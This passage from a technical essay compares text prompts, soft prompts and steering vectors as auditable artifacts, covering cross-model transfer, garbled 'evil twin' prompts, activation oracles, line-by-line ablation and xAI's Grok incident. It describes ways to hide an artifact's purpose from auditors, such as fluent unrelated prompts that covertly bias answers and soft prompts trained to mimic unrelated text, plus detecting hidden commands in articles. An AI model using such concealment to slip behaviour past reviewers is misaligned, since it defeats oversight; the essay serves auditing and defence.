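Let $F(h)$ be everything the model does after layer $\ell$, given the activation $h$. Take any invertible matrix $M$. Rewrite the model so that layer $\ell$ produces $Mh$, and change the later layers to $\tilde{F}(g) = F(M^{-1}g)$. The two changes cancel, and the rewritten model gives exactly the same outputs as the original. Now add the steering vector $v$ to the rewritten model:

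$$\tilde{F}(Mh + v) = F(h + M^{-1}v)$$

This is equivalent to steering the original model along $M^{-1}v$, which is generally a different direction from $v$. For example, if $M$ swaps the first two numbers, a vector that used to change the first now changes what was the second. Getting the original effect requires adding $Mv$.

Two models trained separately differ by at least this much, and no one knows $M$ in advance. Closely related models may be an exception. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Cao and colleagues that steering vectors can transfer between models of the same architectural family.

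Steering strength does not carry over between models either. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much activations vary among texts of the same kind. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, which makes Gemma's standard deviation roughly 600 to 800 times as large. A coefficient $c$ that suits a Llama vector would barely move Gemma's activations. Sadeghi and Becker therefore set the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

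### Maps between models

Several groups have tried to estimate the missing matrix. They collect vectors that should correspond in the two models, such as the activations for the same sentence, and fit a linear map from one set to the other. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are matching vectors from models $A$ and $B$, the simplest version is

$$M^* = \arg\min_M \sum_i \|M a_i - b_i\|^2, \qquad v_B = M^* v_A$$

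Since $M$ can be a rectangular matrix, the two models may have different widths.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map between models on unembedding vectors, the numbers a model uses at its output to score each token. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) describes the same method with a sample of 100,000 tokens. Steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters also steered the 8-billion-parameter model, and in most cases their effect followed a similar trend to that of the original vectors.

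*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fits the map on hidden states instead, so that a vector found with less compute on a small model can be used on a large one. It computes the new vector as $Mv + p$, where $p$ is a constant offset. Including the offset seems questionable, because a steering vector is a difference between activations, and subtracting one mapped activation from another cancels the offset. Sadeghi and Becker leave it out for this reason.

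Murphy and Brostow used a different kind of vector: the direction at a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce a given word, then or later in the text. They fitted maps between language models on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. A pure rotation, which keeps all lengths and angles within the matched space, gave 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map, which is surprisingly good for such a restricted map. However, this figure compares two transferred vectors and doesn't show how well either works relative to the target model's own vector. Pushing a model toward the word "elephant" is also much simpler than making it warm but brief.

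| Map | Fitted on | Access needed to both models |
|---|---|---|
| *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* | Unembedding vectors | The matrix that scores tokens |
| *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* | Hidden states | Activations |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Hidden states on neutral text | Activations |
| Murphy and Brostow | Directions for shared words | Weights and gradients |

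How well a map works depends on what the vector is for. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred vectors that make a model answer in a particular language. They worked well for some languages but not others, and tended to work better for common ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. A vector for the house style may have the same problem, since brevity is closer to a formatting instruction than to a language.

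A direction can steer a model or serve as a probe, which measures how strongly a concept is present in a text. In their main experiment, Sadeghi and Becker transferred both kinds of direction among Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance performance. The steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds for good and poor transfer set in advance, so this is a tendency and not a firm result. Even so, an operator can't assume that a mapped vector that tells warm replies from cold ones will also make replies warmer.

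It is also unclear how often anyone would need a map. Fitting one on hidden states requires activations from the new model, and a company that can get those can instead compute a new vector from its contrast pairs. The pairs are text, so they can be reused on another model as easily as a prompt. A map is more useful when the company has lost the pairs or never had them, for example if someone else supplied the vector. It may also save work when finding the direction took a long search on the first model. In either case, the company still has to choose a layer and a strength again.

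### Retesting after a model change

A prompt can be copied to another model in a second, but its test results apply only to the model on which it was tested. An auditor who receives the exact wording of the house-style prompt and test results from last year's model has no measurement of what the prompt does on the current model.

The company should test the new model with both the optimized prompt and the seed prompt. Suppose the old model scored 60 with the seed prompt and 75 with the optimized one, while the new model scores 80 with the seed prompt and 78 with the optimized one. The optimized prompt raised the old model's score by 15 points but lowers the new model's by 2. The company would miss this if it tested only the optimized prompt and saw the score rise from 75 to 78.

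Such a test needs a large sample. If the company judges 100 replies and finds about 80% acceptable, that score has a standard error of 4 points, so the company could easily miss a loss of 3.10 points, the size of the largest gain from Jev's prompt. Using the same messages with and without the prompt makes the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty between messages cancel out. The company should also check for behavior that its style score doesn't measure, such as unauthorized refunds, since a new model may follow a line about generosity more literally than the old one did.

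To use a steering vector on a new model, the company would usually have to recompute the average on that model, search again for a layer and strength, and rerun the tests. The result is a new artifact, even if the file is still called "warm but brief", and the old test results do not apply to it.

A soft prompt or steering vector will normally cause an error if the two models have different hidden widths, so the operator will notice the problem. If the widths match, the server will add the old vector to the new model's activations and return fluent text without an error. A text prompt never causes a width error, so if a provider updates its model without announcing it, a company that relies on a prompt may have no reason to retest it until customers complain.

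## What can be learned by reading the artifact

An auditor can read the house-style prompt in a few minutes, while the house-style vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. Prompts are more legible, meaning that a person can say what their text means, and this is probably the most common reason for preferring them. But legibility does not show that a prompt is faithful, which requires that the meaning of its text also be the reason the model behaves as it does.

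Suppose a line in the prompt tells the model to apologize only once, and each reply contains one apology. The line might have worked by making the replies shorter, leaving no room for a second apology. Someone who assumed the model was simply following the instruction would then have the wrong explanation, and might wrongly predict how the model answers a customer with two separate complaints.

Predicting what a prompt will do by reading it requires assuming that the model responds to the text for the reasons a person would expect. The usual argument, that prompts are predictable because people can read them, omits this assumption. An automatic search does nothing to make the assumption true, because it keeps whichever prompts score well.

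### A readable prompt for mathematics problems

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) includes the full text of a prompt that GEPA evolved for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with unusually detailed data on its effect. GEPA started from a one-line instruction to solve the problem and put the answer in a box. On 250 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 that the search had not used, the share of answers that matched the reference was 0.852 with the original prompt and 0.908 with the evolved one.

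The evolved prompt is about a page long. It instructs the model to reason internally, check its work, and output only the boxed answer. It calls for exact values, such as 12π instead of 37.7, and specifies how to write the letter of a multiple-choice answer. It also includes some mathematical reminders, such as which surface an equation in cylindrical coordinates describes.

The text fits two explanations for the higher score. The reminders might have helped the model solve more problems, or the output rules might have helped the scoring program recognize answers that the model could already find. Mean output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727, and the median fell from 515 to 263, which favors the second explanation. But a short answer can be wrong, so Giummarra and colleagues also checked every problem on which the two prompts had different results.

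With the evolved prompt, 18 answers previously scored as wrong were scored as right, and 4 previously scored as right were scored as wrong, a net gain of 14 out of 250, or 5.6 percentage points. In 12 of the 18, the model had reached its 4,096-token limit under the original prompt without producing a readable answer. In the other six, the original answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference, but the scorer rejected its form, such as 106 instead of 106°. The researchers found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics, though they could not inspect the reasoning in the 12 unfinished answers.

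The reader who credited the output rules was closer to the truth, but the text doesn't really explain the 12 unfinished answers. "Output only the box" most obviously means that the model should skip the written explanation after it has finished reasoning. In these cases the model apparently never finished reasoning, so the new prompt must have shortened the reasoning itself. Yet the prompt also tells the model to work carefully and verify its computation, which seems likely to lengthen the reasoning. If the 12 answers had been 727 tokens long, that alone would have lowered the mean by about 160 tokens, over 40% of the total drop.

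The search history also casts doubt on the simplest explanation of why the prompt works, that the box-only rule produced most of the gain. GEPA's first revision introduced that rule and the preference for exact values. It raised the validation score, which combines correctness with formatting and completed calls, from 0.859 to 0.868. The second revision added the multiple-choice rule and the mathematical reminders, and the score rose to 0.919. Most of the gain therefore came after the box-only rule was in place. However, with only 100 validation problems, the first gain, of less than one point, could easily be noise, and the second revision may also have reworded the box-only rule. Only tests that remove individual lines could settle the question.

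Giummarra and colleagues also evolved a prompt for HotpotQA's multi-document questions. It tells the model to answer quickly, not to overthink, and never to return an empty answer. With this prompt, the mean time per answer rose from 15.2 to 21.7 seconds, and the share of answers in an acceptable format (not empty and at most 120 characters long) fell from 97.2% to 94.0%. The longer prompt takes some extra time to process, so the advice about speed may have helped a little, but few people who read the prompt would predict slower answers.

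It is also hard to judge from the text how much a given line matters. GEPA's HotpotQA prompt tells the model to copy full phrases, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". A second optimizer, SkillOpt, produced instructions with a similar rule. Even though the rules are similar, SkillOpt's instructions lowered the score by 6.18 points, while GEPA's prompt lowered it by only 0.64, which is within the noise.

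Each of these results comes from a single optimizer run, and another run might have produced a prompt whose text was a better guide. A reader can quite reliably predict how many input tokens the prompt will add. On a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, a separately evolved MATH-500 prompt raised the average input from roughly 163 to 1,414 tokens. Total tokens per answer rose by 63%, even though the model wrote less.

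### Evil twins

GEPA's prompts are at least legible. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, showed that a search over tokens can find prompts that work but look like nonsense. They start with a readable prompt $p^*$, sample 100 replies $d_1, \dots, d_n$ to it from a model, and look for another prompt $p$ that would produce similar replies. They measure the gap between the two prompts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when both produce exactly the same distribution of replies. From the samples they estimate it as

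$$\hat{d}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\big]$$

The first term does not depend on $p$, so the search only needs to maximize the probability of the sampled replies under $p$. It uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a gradient-guided method that swaps one token at a time. The objective does not reward ordinary language, and the resulting "evil twin" is usually garbled.

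For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", for example, the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with an estimated divergence of 3.7. The researchers also showed GPT-4 the 100 replies and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", is readable but has a divergence of 19.4. The search result includes *két*, Hungarian for "two", while GPT-4's guess omits the number. Across 100 prompts, a search starting from GPT-4's guess found a closer match about 92% of the time.

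The twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues tested 100 twins made on Vicuna 7B, an open model, on models from 2023 and 2024. With GPT-4 as the judge, Gemini Pro received the top rating on 75 of the 100, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. This is a much looser test than the divergence, because the judge only rated whether each reply answered the original prompt. A twin that still contains "aerate soil" has a good chance of passing. The results also don't show whether the twins would work on models from late 2026.

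The method is relevant to the house style because the search needs only the replies, not the prompt that produced them. Melamed and colleagues suggest optimizing a prompt on a person's old emails so that a model can write new ones in the same style. The company could try this with its 200 staff replies and an open model, but it might get a prompt that no manager can read. Adding a penalty for unnatural text made the twins more fluent but usually made the match worse. Restricting the search to common English word pieces removed many of the odd characters without significantly changing the match.

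### Which parts of a garbled prompt matter

Later work suggests that the twins are easier to interpret than they look. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied 208 ten-token prompts that each made the model Pythia-6.9B produce one particular continuation. They could shorten 73.2% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens, without changing the continuation. The last token was almost always essential, and it often led naturally into the continuation. Some of the other tokens were keywords that only related words could replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Others were fillers, which the researchers could not delete but could replace with many unrelated tokens.

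The four researchers also marked the tokens they thought were important. Marked tokens had a median of 2 harmless substitutes, compared with 15 for unmarked ones, so the researchers' judgment was clearly better than chance. But they could see the continuation, unlike someone who reads a prompt to predict what it will do.

Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens in each position and found that 76.4% of the original tokens had at least one harmless substitute. This is in some tension with the 2023 paper, in which replacing a token with an unknown-token marker disrupted the twins more than it disrupted natural prompts. Both results can be right, since a token may be replaceable by "Iran" but not by the marker.

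Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, deleted each token in turn and measured the resulting divergence. In both optimized and natural prompts, one token usually had a much larger effect than the others, and it was often a punctuation mark. In the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the final period had an influence of 14.80, compared with 7.65 for "Tom" and 2.13 for "played". A person asked to pick out the important parts of that sentence would surely not choose the period. The model was small and trained on children's stories, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models.

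The same paper reports that a simple classifier using a small part of the model's activations could separate garbled prompts from their readable counterparts with high accuracy. An auditor with white-box access could use the classifier to flag prompts for closer study. It probably wouldn't flag a prompt from GEPA, because it was trained on prompts from token-by-token searches and GEPA writes ordinary English.

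### Fluent prompts about something else

Accepting only prompts in plain English may not be enough for an auditor. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for fluent prompts that have nothing to do with the task. A language model writes 24 candidates about things like tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejects any that contain words from the task, such as "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics. The search keeps the five that score best, has the language model write variations on them, and repeats this for three rounds. The search needs only black-box access.

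With the prompts it found, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.24% over seven benchmarks, compared with 67.99% for PromptWizard, an optimizer whose prompts do discuss the task. On three smaller models, the averages ranged from 0.36 points below PromptWizard's to 3.58 points above. Some of the gain may again come from getting the model to finish and format its answers. With the standard prompts, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 47% to 83% of GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic problems, which seems low for a model of its size.

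The prompts that cause unwanted behavior are more worrying. Batorski and colleagues looked for prompts that make a model always choose option A, without mentioning options or choices. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A 99.87% of the time with such a prompt and 89.90% of the time when told outright to pick the first answer. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 81.53% and 35.20%. The method did much worse when the goal was to make Qwen3.5-27B always answer with a prime number. The unrelated prompts succeeded in 15.37% of cases and the direct order in 65.66%.

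These "unrelated" prompts can still be somewhat related to the task. For the option A experiment, the researchers steered the search toward themes of being first. An auditor might find a page about first place suspicious if they knew what to look for, but would otherwise probably see an odd, harmless persona. A similarity score between prompt and task would not help much, because the unrelated prompts scored about as low as random text.

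The researchers also tried prompts made mostly of meaningless characters. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, these raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy about as much as the fluent prompts did (to 55.19%, against 54.44%). But they made the model choose option A only 56.67% of the time, compared with 99.73% for the fluent prompts. A prompt's meaning therefore seems to matter when the goal is a specific behavior. This gives some support to reading prompts to learn what they do, though a reader would not easily guess the connection between the meaning and the behavior.

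A prompt's effect also depends heavily on the model. OLMo-3-7B scored 89.66% on GSM8K with a prompt found for it, but Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only 37.83% with the same prompt, well below the 53.20% it reached with a prompt found for it. A reader therefore cannot predict a prompt's effect from its text alone.

These experiments show that reading a prompt can reveal an explicit instruction to promise refunds or hide a fee, but cannot establish that a prompt without such an instruction is harmless. Some legible prompts contain hardly any instructions, such as those in the chess experiment that consisted mostly of worked examples.

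### Words near a soft prompt

A soft prompt has no text, but an auditor can look up the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings are closest to each of its vectors. Lester and colleagues found that a vector's five nearest tokens usually had related meanings. For prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the nearest tokens often included words like "science" and "engineering", and about 20% of the questions were in the nature and science category. The nearest tokens made little sense when read as a sequence. For the house style, an auditor might see words related to apologies and parcels, but no rule about how to use them.

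Worse, someone can choose these words in advance. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts to do one task while staying close to text about something else. If $t$ is the chosen text, $E(t)$ its embeddings and $k$ its length in tokens, they minimized

$$\ell'(P) = \ell(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\|P - E(t)\|^2}{k}$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on the task and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the training pulls the vectors toward the text. A soft prompt that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative could thus have nearest words that describe a different task, or even a piece of computer code.

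"Prompt Waywardness" tested whether a continuous prompt can still perform its task when the words nearest to its vectors form an unrelated text. The tests used GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, with 62 unrelated texts for each. On movie reviews, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by 98.1%, and average accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%. On four of the five tasks, the overlap was at least 94% and the relative loss in accuracy was 2% or less. On the fifth, TREC, where the task is to classify questions by the type of answer they call for, the overlap was 86.1% and the loss was 2.3%.

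This works because looking up the nearest token ignores most of the information in a vector. All the vectors in a region of the space share the same nearest token, and training can move a vector to whatever position in that region suits the task. The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts. With only four vectors, the overlap stayed below 60%.

Khashabi and colleagues deliberately trained these soft prompts to hide one task behind another task's description, which ordinary training probably wouldn't do. They also used GPT-2 Large, a small, old model. Still, an auditor can't rely on the nearest words of a soft prompt if its supplier has a motive to mislead. Even without such a motive, the nearest words may have little to do with how the prompt works. In the earlier experiment, replacing BERT's soft prompts with their nearest tokens removed almost all of their accuracy.

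### Contrast pairs as readable evidence

Opening a steering vector's file is pointless without a tool to interpret it. The vector is easiest to audit when the company can also hand over the contrast pairs, which are ordinary text. An auditor can read all 200 house-style pairs in an afternoon.

The auditor should look for anything that differs on average between the two halves, since it can end up in the vector. Suppose that 30 of the 200 staff replies offer a refund and none of the unmodified model's replies do. If $s$ is the average difference in style and $r$ is the extra difference that a refund offer makes to the activations, then roughly

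$$v = s + \frac{30}{200}\,r = s + 0.15\,r$$

At strength $c = 4$, the server adds $0.6\,r$ to the activations of every reply, including replies to customers who have no right to a refund. This would be very hard to find in the 4,096 numbers, but a reader can find it in the pairs with a few minutes of counting. The company can fix it fairly easily by removing or rewriting those 30 pairs and recomputing the average.

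Reading the contrast pairs used to build a steering vector shows what could have gone into the vector, but not what the vector does. On one of Panickssery and colleagues' tests, their sycophancy vector made the model slightly less sycophantic, even though the pairs were very clean and anyone reading them would have expected the opposite.

### Nearest output tokens and sparse autoencoders

Researchers use several tools to try to describe the direction itself. The simplest multiplies the vector $v$ by $W_U$, the matrix that converts the model's final activations into a score for each token. The vector most directly promotes the tokens with the highest values in $W_U v$. The logit lens is the same operation applied to ordinary activations.

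The problem is that steering usually happens in a middle layer, and all the later layers react to the change. If $q$ is the sum of those reactions, the change in the scores (leaving aside the model's final rescaling step) is

$$\Delta z = W_U\,(c\,v + q)$$

A list of nearest tokens reflects only the $c\,v$ part. This may be enough to identify a vector that makes the model talk about elephants, but a house style is harder to recognize from such a list. Brevity depends largely on when the model stops writing, and warmth on how whole sentences are phrased, so the top tokens could easily be punctuation and word fragments.

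A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network behind Goodfire's features, offers a richer description. It computes feature values $f$ for an activation $x$, most of them zero for any given text, and rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad x \approx W_d f + b_d$$

An autoencoder's description of the house-style vector, such as "gratitude" plus "short sentences", would help an auditor, but it may be unreliable. The autoencoder learned from activations, and a steering vector, as a difference between activations, can be quite unlike anything in the training data. A steering vector can also point away from a feature, and the autoencoder cannot show this because its ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a feature for formal apologies averages 2.0 in the model's replies and 0.5 in the staff's. The difference is −1.5, which ReLU would replace with zero,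 so the description would omit that the vector suppresses formal apologies.

The contrast pairs provide a way around this. One can run the autoencoder on the activations from both halves of each pair and subtract the feature values, because

$$x^+ - x^- \approx W_d\,(f^+ - f^-)$$

The offset $b_d$ cancels, and the −1.5 now appears. The approximation error remains, and a label such as "gratitude" is still someone's summary of the texts that activate a feature. A causal test is needed to determine whether steering with the feature has the effect its label suggests.

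### Asking another model about the vector

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a language model to take activations and a written question as input and answer in plain language. They trained these oracles on about a million examples of answering questions about system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after a passage. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B. An auditor could give an oracle the house-style vector and ask how the vector would change a reply.

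Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens. In a test with hidden instructions in an encoded form, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. They also gave oracles the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which is closer to a steering vector. The oracles often identified the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, about as well as existing tools did.

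The way the oracle receives a vector limits what it can report. It adds $v$ to its own activation $h$ at a placeholder token after rescaling it:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Multiplying $v$ by any positive number leaves $h'$ unchanged, so the oracle gives the same answer whether the company runs its vector at $c = 1$ or $c = 10$, even though the model might produce warm replies at one setting and nonsense at the other.

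*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that oracles invent details and give answers too vague to be wrong. They can also succeed by reconstructing the text around an activation, in which case they add nothing to what a reader of the text would know. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right half the time, no better than chance. But the score it gave to "Yes" was higher for a randomly chosen sycophantic example than for a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. An auditor should therefore compare these scores across several vectors and not rely on the answer alone.

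The order of the options can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, presents the options in both orders, and averages the results.

Keeping only the answers an oracle gives consistently can make it more reliable, but can leave an auditor with no usable answer to most questions. In Bauer and colleagues' experiments, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time on a secret-word task. They then asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy on those answers rose to 94.3%, but they covered only 19.4% of the questions.

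A steering vector is also a difficult input for an oracle because it is just one vector. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to change its mind mid-reasoning, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. An auditor of the house-style vector could instead give the oracle a series of activations from a steered reply, but would then be studying the model's behavior on one message rather than reading the artifact.

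Bauer and colleagues raised their overall benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435 (where zero is chance) by improving the conversational training data and feeding in activations from several layers, among other changes, but they still report frequent hallucinations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. These would be hard for an auditor to notice, since an oracle that misses one concept may still answer other questions well.

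Bauer and colleagues expect natural language autoencoders, a newer method from 2026, to become a better starting point. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it. In this method, the compressed form is a written description of the activation, and one can check how much of the activation the description preserves. But some steered states correspond to no text prompt, so some useful vectors may not have a good description in words.

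### The house-style prompt and vector side by side

In the fairest comparison, the auditor gets everything the company has on file for both the prompt and the vector. Comparing a readable prompt with a vector alone would be unfair, as would counting the 200 staff replies only in the vector's favor, since the prompt search used them too.

| Question | Prompt, with its search history | Vector, with its settings and 200 pairs |
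|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Usually clear from the text | Clear from comparing the two halves of the pairs |
| Might it encourage refunds? | Look for a line about refunds or generosity | Count refund offers in each half |
| How strong is the effect? | Needs a test | The setting is on file, but its effect needs a test |
| What about a customer who threatens to sue? | There may be a line about it | Probably nothing, unless a pair happens to cover it |
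| What does it add to each request? | Count its tokens | No tokens |

The prompt's main advantage is that it can state conditions. A reader who sees "Apologize once, unless the customer reports an injury" learns what should happen in a case that none of the 200 messages covers. If the model follows the instruction, the reader can also predict what it will do in that case. The vector adds the same direction to every reply, and its pairs contain no exceptions, so a reader could not learn this by studying them.

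The pairs have the advantage of showing the style itself. A search may turn 200 replies into "be warm and concise", and a manager who reads that line learns almost nothing about how the replies will sound. Reading twenty of the staff replies would give a much better idea of the target. But the company has those replies, and should show them to the auditor, whichever artifact it uses.

Being able to read a prompt also makes it easier to object to what it says. A manager who finds "always thank the customer for their patience" in the optimized prompt can tell the company to remove it, and anyone can delete the line and rerun the tests. To remove the same behavior from the vector, someone must suspect that it is there, then find the pairs that produced it, change them, and compute a new vector.

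## Tracing a behavior to the prompt or the vector

Deleting a line from a prompt and rerunning the tests is also the basic way to find out what the line does. Suppose the reply about the missing lamp promises a refund that the customer has no right to, and the company wants to know why. It may be asking whether the prompt or vector caused the promise at all, since the model might have made it anyway. It may also be asking which part was responsible, or whether the promise came from the concept the author had in mind. For example, a line about generosity might make the model more generous, or it might just make replies longer, which leaves more room for promises.

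### Removing the whole artifact

The company can test whether an artifact caused a behavior by having the model answer the same messages with and without the artifact. One reply in each condition is not enough, because the model samples its words and a refund promise can appear by chance. Suppose 100 replies written with the prompt contain 30 refund promises, and 100 written without it contain 2. The prompt accounts for about 28 of the 30 promises, but nobody can be certain that the promise to the lamp customer was one of those 28.

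The same test works for a text prompt, a soft prompt or a steering vector. With a text prompt, the company has to decide what counts as running the model without it. If the company deletes the whole prompt, the model no longer knows that it is answering for a shop, and its replies may change in ways unrelated to the house style. The seed prompt is a better comparison, but the result then depends on what the seed contains. A steering vector has an obvious baseline, $c = 0$, which leaves the prompt and the message unchanged.

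### Deleting one line at a time

A text prompt divides into lines, so the company can look for the part responsible for a behavior by deleting each line in turn. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026. Users had been complaining since early March that Claude Code, its programming tool, had become worse. On 16 April, after several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task required more detail. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line in place. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

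Anthropic could have run the same kind of deletion experiment before the release, but the deletions revealed the problem only with the broader tests. Deleting lines also could not have explained most of the complaints, which began six weeks before the line was added. Anthropic traced those complaints to a lower default setting for how long the model reasons and a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, both of which were outside the prompt.

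Anthropic says that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Single deletions handle combinations badly. Suppose that line A of the house-style prompt says "Always end with a concrete offer" and line B says "Be generous to customers who have had a bad experience". The company tests every combination while leaving the rest of the prompt alone:

| Lines in the prompt | Replies that promise a refund |
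|---|---|
| A and B | 30% |
| A only | 2% |
| B only | 2% |
| Neither | 2% |

Deleting either line A or line B from the full prompt lowers the rate of refund promises by 28 points. The two drops add up to 56 points, twice the whole effect. Someone who saw only the single deletions might conclude that each line causes refund promises by itself and warn other teams against line A, which is harmless without B.

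The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If A and B were both instructions to be generous, worded differently, either one might be enough to produce the 30%. Deleting only one of them would then change nothing, so both would wrongly appear to have no effect.

### Regression over many random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many parts of a text at once. They describe each shortened text by a row of ones and zeros, $v$, with a one for every part that they keep. In each run they keep every part with probability one half, and compute $f(v)$, the probability that the model would give its original reply. They then fit

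$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j$$

and use the weight $w_j$ as the score for part $j$. The left side is the log-odds of the reply. It can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so it is easier to predict with a sum. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights in a way that sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because usually only a handful of sentences affect a given statement. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, which would need 98 separate deletions one at a time.

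To trace only the refund promise, the company would replace $f(v)$ with the probability of that sentence, given the reply up to that point. Either version needs an interface that returns the probability of text the company supplies, which many text APIs don't provide. The company could instead generate new replies for every shortened prompt and count the promises, but this takes many more runs. It also measures something slightly different, since the probability of one exact sentence can fall while the model still promises refunds in other words.

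Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on three sets of articles and documents. With only 32 runs, it matched or beat single deletions and several methods based on the models' internals. It may work less well on a page of instructions than on an article, because an answer about an article often rests on two or three sentences, while most lines of a style prompt probably affect every reply a little.

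The method seems better suited to finding a single line that takes over a reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid commands in articles and checked whether the method gave the command the highest score. They report that it did more than 95% of the time, but their detailed results vary, with rates of 90% and 85% for two kinds of attack on Phi-3-mini, each with about twenty examples, and about 99% for the attack on Llama-3-8B. In one of the misses, the command changed the reply only slightly.

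Applied to lines A and B, the regression does better than single deletions but still misleads. Fitted to the four combinations without LASSO's penalty, it gives each line a weight of 1.52. The credit no longer adds up to twice the effect, but line A still appears to do something on its own. The fitted formula also predicts refund promises in 17% of replies with both lines, where the true rate is 30%, and in 4% with either line alone, where it is 2%. Adding a term for the pair fixes this:

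$$\log\frac{f}{1-f} = b + w_A v_A + w_B v_B + w_{AB}\, v_A v_B$$

Now $w_A$ and $w_B$ are both zero, $w_{AB}$ is 3.04, and the formula gets all four rates right.

The problem is the number of such terms. A 20-line prompt has 190 pairs of lines and 1,140 triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the few combinations that matter without listing every possible one. On inputs too long for listing, its results predicted the model's behavior considerably better than methods that score each part separately. In one example with 128 sentences, and therefore 341,376 possible triples, it picked out the three sentences that people had marked as belonging together. A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), aims to do this with fewer calls to the model.

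Deleting part of a prompt can also change the meaning of what remains. If a prompt says "Pass any report of an injury to a supervisor. Otherwise, apologize once", deleting the first sentence leaves an "otherwise" that refers to nothing. A sentence in the reply may also depend more on the reply's previous sentence than on the prompt. Once the model has promised a refund, "The money will arrive in five days" follows almost automatically, so every line of the prompt may score close to zero for that sentence.

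Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few random deletions and checking whether the fitted formula predicts them. With lines A and B, this check would expose the gap between 17% and 30%.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

Most of these difficulties appear in the best-known case of an operator blaming particular lines of a prompt. On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to a code path upstream of the bot had brought a set of old instructions back into use around 11 p.m. on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

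xAI says that it "conducted multiple ablations and experiments to pinpoint the main culprits", an ablation being a test with something removed. It named three lines as responsible. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging above its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already shown, including hate speech.

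xAI blamed both a code path and three lines of text. The code path put the lines into the prompt, and the lines then affected the replies. A company that looked only at its prompt file might have found nothing wrong.

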